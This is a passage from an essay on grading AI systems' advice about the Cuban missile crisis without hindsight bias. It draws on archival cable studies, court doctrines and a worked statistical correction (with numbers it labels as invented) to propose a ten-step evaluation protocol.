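The tester must also fix the rubric and any answer key before graders learn the outcome, or they may decide afterwards that the features of the successful option were the important ones. This doesn't help if the person writing the rubric already knows the outcome, as everyone would with Cuba. Gill and colleagues recommend adversarial collaboration, in which scholars with competing interpretations agree in advance on what evidence would count. Similarly, a historian who admires the blockade and one who thinks the air strike was defensible could write the rubric together. Each would have a reason to object to questions that favour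 the other's view, though both may share assumptions that seem natural because they know the outcome.

### Judgements made at the time

Graders can sometimes use judgements recorded during the Cuban missile crisis instead of their own reconstructions, because those records cannot contain hindsight about how it ended. *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*, for instance, shows what analysts thought of the missiles on 19 October.

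American diplomatic cables allow a large-scale comparison of judgements made at the time with later ones. Diplomats and officials sent about 1.95 million surviving cables between 1973 and 1979. State Department historians later published 1,723 of them, or 0.09%, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary record. Two historians familiar with the period estimated how important each cable had seemed when it was sent, using a score they built from 22 features, such as its secrecy level and whether it was marked for the Secretary of State.

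The score was informative. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events such as the Iranian revolution. But it was poor at finding the published cables among so many others. For 1979, the best cut-off picked out 770 cables, only 17 of which were among the 168 that the official historians chose. A model trained on the choices for 1973 to 1978 picked out 200, 27 of which the historians had chosen. One cable that the model ranked very low was part of a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people, which later historians found significant.

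This comparison concerns importance, not soundness, and the official selection is not a definitive record of which cables mattered. The score is also a reconstruction by historians who knew how the decade had gone. The comparison is still useful for writing a case file. A tester who takes her documents from a published collection gets a selection made by people who knew how events turned out. She would do better to include routine cables and to choose partly by how widely and urgently officials circulated each paper at the time.

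Judgements made at the time about the decision itself need more caution. Kennedy's own estimate of the chance of war comes from Sorensen, who published it after the crisis. Officials may also exaggerate a danger to win an argument. Even if most of Kennedy's advisers had favoured a strike, that would not show that a strike was wise. The tester can record which options officials argued for and refuse to fail advice merely for choosing one of them, but she should still let graders criticise the reasoning.

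### What courts do

Courts have had to judge decisions after the harm for centuries, and some of their rules seem designed to deal with hindsight. Rachlinski argues in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts* (2000), as he did in *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight* (1998), that no practical method restores the view people had before the event. He says courts cope by withholding information that nobody could have had beforehand, or by applying a standard that existed before the harm.

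The rule on later repairs is an example of the first approach. If a city adds a railing after someone falls from a bridge, the injured person generally can't use the railing to prove that the city was negligent. In the Cuban case, the equivalent is the direct communications link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. A grader who knows about the link may fault an adviser for not proposing one, even though it was a lesson from the crisis.

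Under the rule, American courts may still admit evidence of a repair for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when the defendant disputes it. Eberwine (2005) argues for fixing this feasibility exception in *Hindsight Bias and the Subsequent Remedial Measures Rule*. A tester needs a similarly narrow exception. If an adviser claims that no faster channel to Moscow was technically possible, the later link is relevant to whether the claim was true.

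The second approach relies on standards set in advance. Courts treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence that a defendant was careful, and doctors are generally not liable if they followed accepted medical practice. The business judgment rule goes further and protects company directors from liability for merely negligent business decisions, so a judge does not have to decide whether a failed investment was foolish. A tester could copy this rule by passing any recommendation the adviser had properly researched. But she could not then mark down the invented advice to bomb the missile sites, which was thorough but hard to reconcile with its own premises.

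Rachlinski acknowledges that withholding evidence leaves the court with fewer relevant facts, which does more harm than good if the bias is small. He also acknowledges that courts may cite hindsight as an excuse to dismiss claims from people they dislike.

An answer key that lists approved options could also reward an AI system for timid advice, much as English trust law rewarded timid investing. In the eighteenth century, English courts protected trustees who bought investments on an approved list, which contained only government bonds. Trustees who bought anything else had to make up any loss. By the middle of the nineteenth century the list included a few shares, such as those of the East India Company, but trustees still tended to choose safe investments with low returns.

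According to Rachlinski, courts guard against hindsight more often in cases that juries usually decide than in cases that judges decide themselves. He suggests that judges notice bias more easily in other people than in themselves. For the same reason, a tester who grades the advice herself should not assume that only other graders need safeguards.

### Measuring the gap and subtracting it

The outcome will probably still have some influence on the grades, and sometimes the tester won't think to hide it until after the graders have finished. She can then use other cases to estimate the effect and adjust the marks. The numbers in this example are invented.

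Twelve graders each score advice on 30 obscure practice cases from 0 to 10. For each case, four graders read a good outcome, four read a bad one and four read none. The tester rotates these versions so that every grader sees each case only once and gets ten cases of each kind.

| Ending | Average mark | Difference from no ending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | |
| Good | 6.9 | +0.5 |
| Bad | 5.0 | −1.4 |

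The group without an ending is necessary because the two effects may differ in size, as they did for the Dutch doctors. The correction is

adjusted mark = raw mark − (average mark with that ending − average mark with no ending)

Suppose the same graders have already scored two AI systems on real cases, knowing how the cases ended. System C got 5.8 on cases that ended badly, and System D got 7.0 on cases that ended well.

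| | Raw mark | Correction | Adjusted mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 5.8 | +1.4 | 7.2 |
| System D | 7.0 | −0.5 | 6.5 |

The correction reverses the order, but the tester should check how certain it is. Each average in the practice cases rests on 120 marks. If individual marks have a standard deviation of 2 and are independent, the gap of 1.9 between good and bad endings has a standard error of

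2 × √(1/120 + 1/120) ≈ 0.26

If each system's raw mark has a standard error of 0.2, the adjusted difference of 0.7 has a standard error of

√(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.26²) ≈ 0.38

The difference is a little less than two standard errors, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because endings will sway some graders more than others. The tester therefore can't confidently say that C is better. She also can't say that D is better, although its raw marks were 1.2 higher. She should report both sets of marks and explain that the ranking depends on the correction.

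Subtracting the gap is valid only if the whole gap is an error. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, says that discussions of hindsight in law have not adequately separated the bias from the rational use of outcomes to infer what another person believed. When graders can't see what an official knew, the outcome is evidence of it, and subtracting the full gap would discard that evidence. Graders have much less to infer when the advice is based on a shared case file.

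The practice cases must also resemble the real ones. The Dutch doctors' grades for excellent care hardly depended on the ending, so an average correction would be too large for excellent advice and could raise a mark of 9 above 10. If the tester has enough cases, she should estimate the gap separately for good, middling and poor advice. She also needs practice cases in which the adviser disagrees with the leader, because the ending then results from the option the adviser rejected. A good ending may lower the mark for such advice, in which case the correction would have the opposite sign.

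Subtraction is hardest for a famous crisis. The tester can't persuade historians that the blockade led to war, so she has to use a gap measured on obscure episodes, where graders learned the ending from a sentence a few minutes earlier. Historians have known how the Cuban crisis ended for decades and have read many explanations of it. Their bias could be larger than the measured gap, or smaller if they have learned to allow for it, so subtracting 0.5 from every mark for recommending the blockade would be little more than a guess.

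### A protocol for October 1962

A tester could combine these methods to grade advice on the Cuban crisis as follows. The note after each step shows whether the step rests on experiments or only on reasoning.

1. The coordinator, who will not mark any advice, writes down the date of the decision (20 October 1962), whose aims the advice should serve and how she will analyse the marks. *Reasoning, with some support from Rachlinski's comparison of judges and juries.*
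2. An archivist compiles the case file from papers dated no later than 20 October, including routine ones, and gives preference to those that officials circulated urgently at the time. A second archivist removes modern introductions and any passage that reveals Kennedy's choice. *Reasoning. The cables show that later selections differ from contemporary judgements, but nobody has tested whether this changes grades.*
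3. Two historians who disagree about the crisis write the rubric and list the options that officials argued for at the time. Every question must refer to something in the file, and no recommendation counts as the right answer. The coordinator seals the rubric before any AI system sees the file. *Reasoning.*
4. The coordinator collects several replies from each system, removes the systems' names and shuffles the replies. *Reasoning.*
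5. Six specialists in the Cold War receive the real file, and six trained analysts from other fields receive a disguised version. Each panel marks every reply. *Experiments support hiding the ending and averaging several graders' marks. Whether a disguise would work for Cuba is untested.*
6. Before marking, each grader estimates the chance that a strike would lead to a wider war, and the chance that a blockade would. The specialists also describe two ways in which the blockade could have failed. *Experiments on judged odds, with mixed results.*
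7. The graders mark the replies and submit their marks, which they cannot change. The coordinator then asks the analysts whether they recognised the crisis, tells them how it ended and collects a second set of marks. *Experiments show that people misremember their earlier estimates once they know the answer. The rest is reasoning.*
8. In separate sessions, all twelve graders mark the 30 practice cases with rotated endings. *Experiments.*
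9. The coordinator publishes every first mark, with the average and range for each reply, and reports the two panels separately. She also gives a measure of agreement beyond chance. If seven graders think a recommendation sound and five do not, she reports seven to five and not "sound". *Reasoning.*
10. She reports the practice gap beside the Cuban marks but does not subtract it from the specialists' marks. If the gap is larger than the difference between two systems that recommended different options, she does not rank them. *Reasoning.*

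The coordinator should report the marks of analysts who recognise the crisis separately. These analysts may also know more history than the others, so a difference between the two groups could reflect knowledge as well as hindsight. If nearly all the analysts recognise the crisis, the second panel no longer serves its purpose, and the tester has only specialists' opinions, with a warning that hindsight may have affected them.

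A language model could replace some of the graders in steps 6 to 8, but it should be grouped with the specialists because its training data very probably covered the crisis. None of the steps prevents the AI system that gives the advice from also using information about the blockade from its training.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure. A tester could do so on the practice cases by having half of her graders use every step except the hidden ending, while the other half grade in the ordinary way. Both groups would read good and bad endings assigned at random. If the gap between grades for good and bad endings is as wide in the first group as in the second, the sealed rubric, written estimates and imagined alternatives have not kept the result out of the grade, and her effort would be better spent finding cases that her graders don't know.
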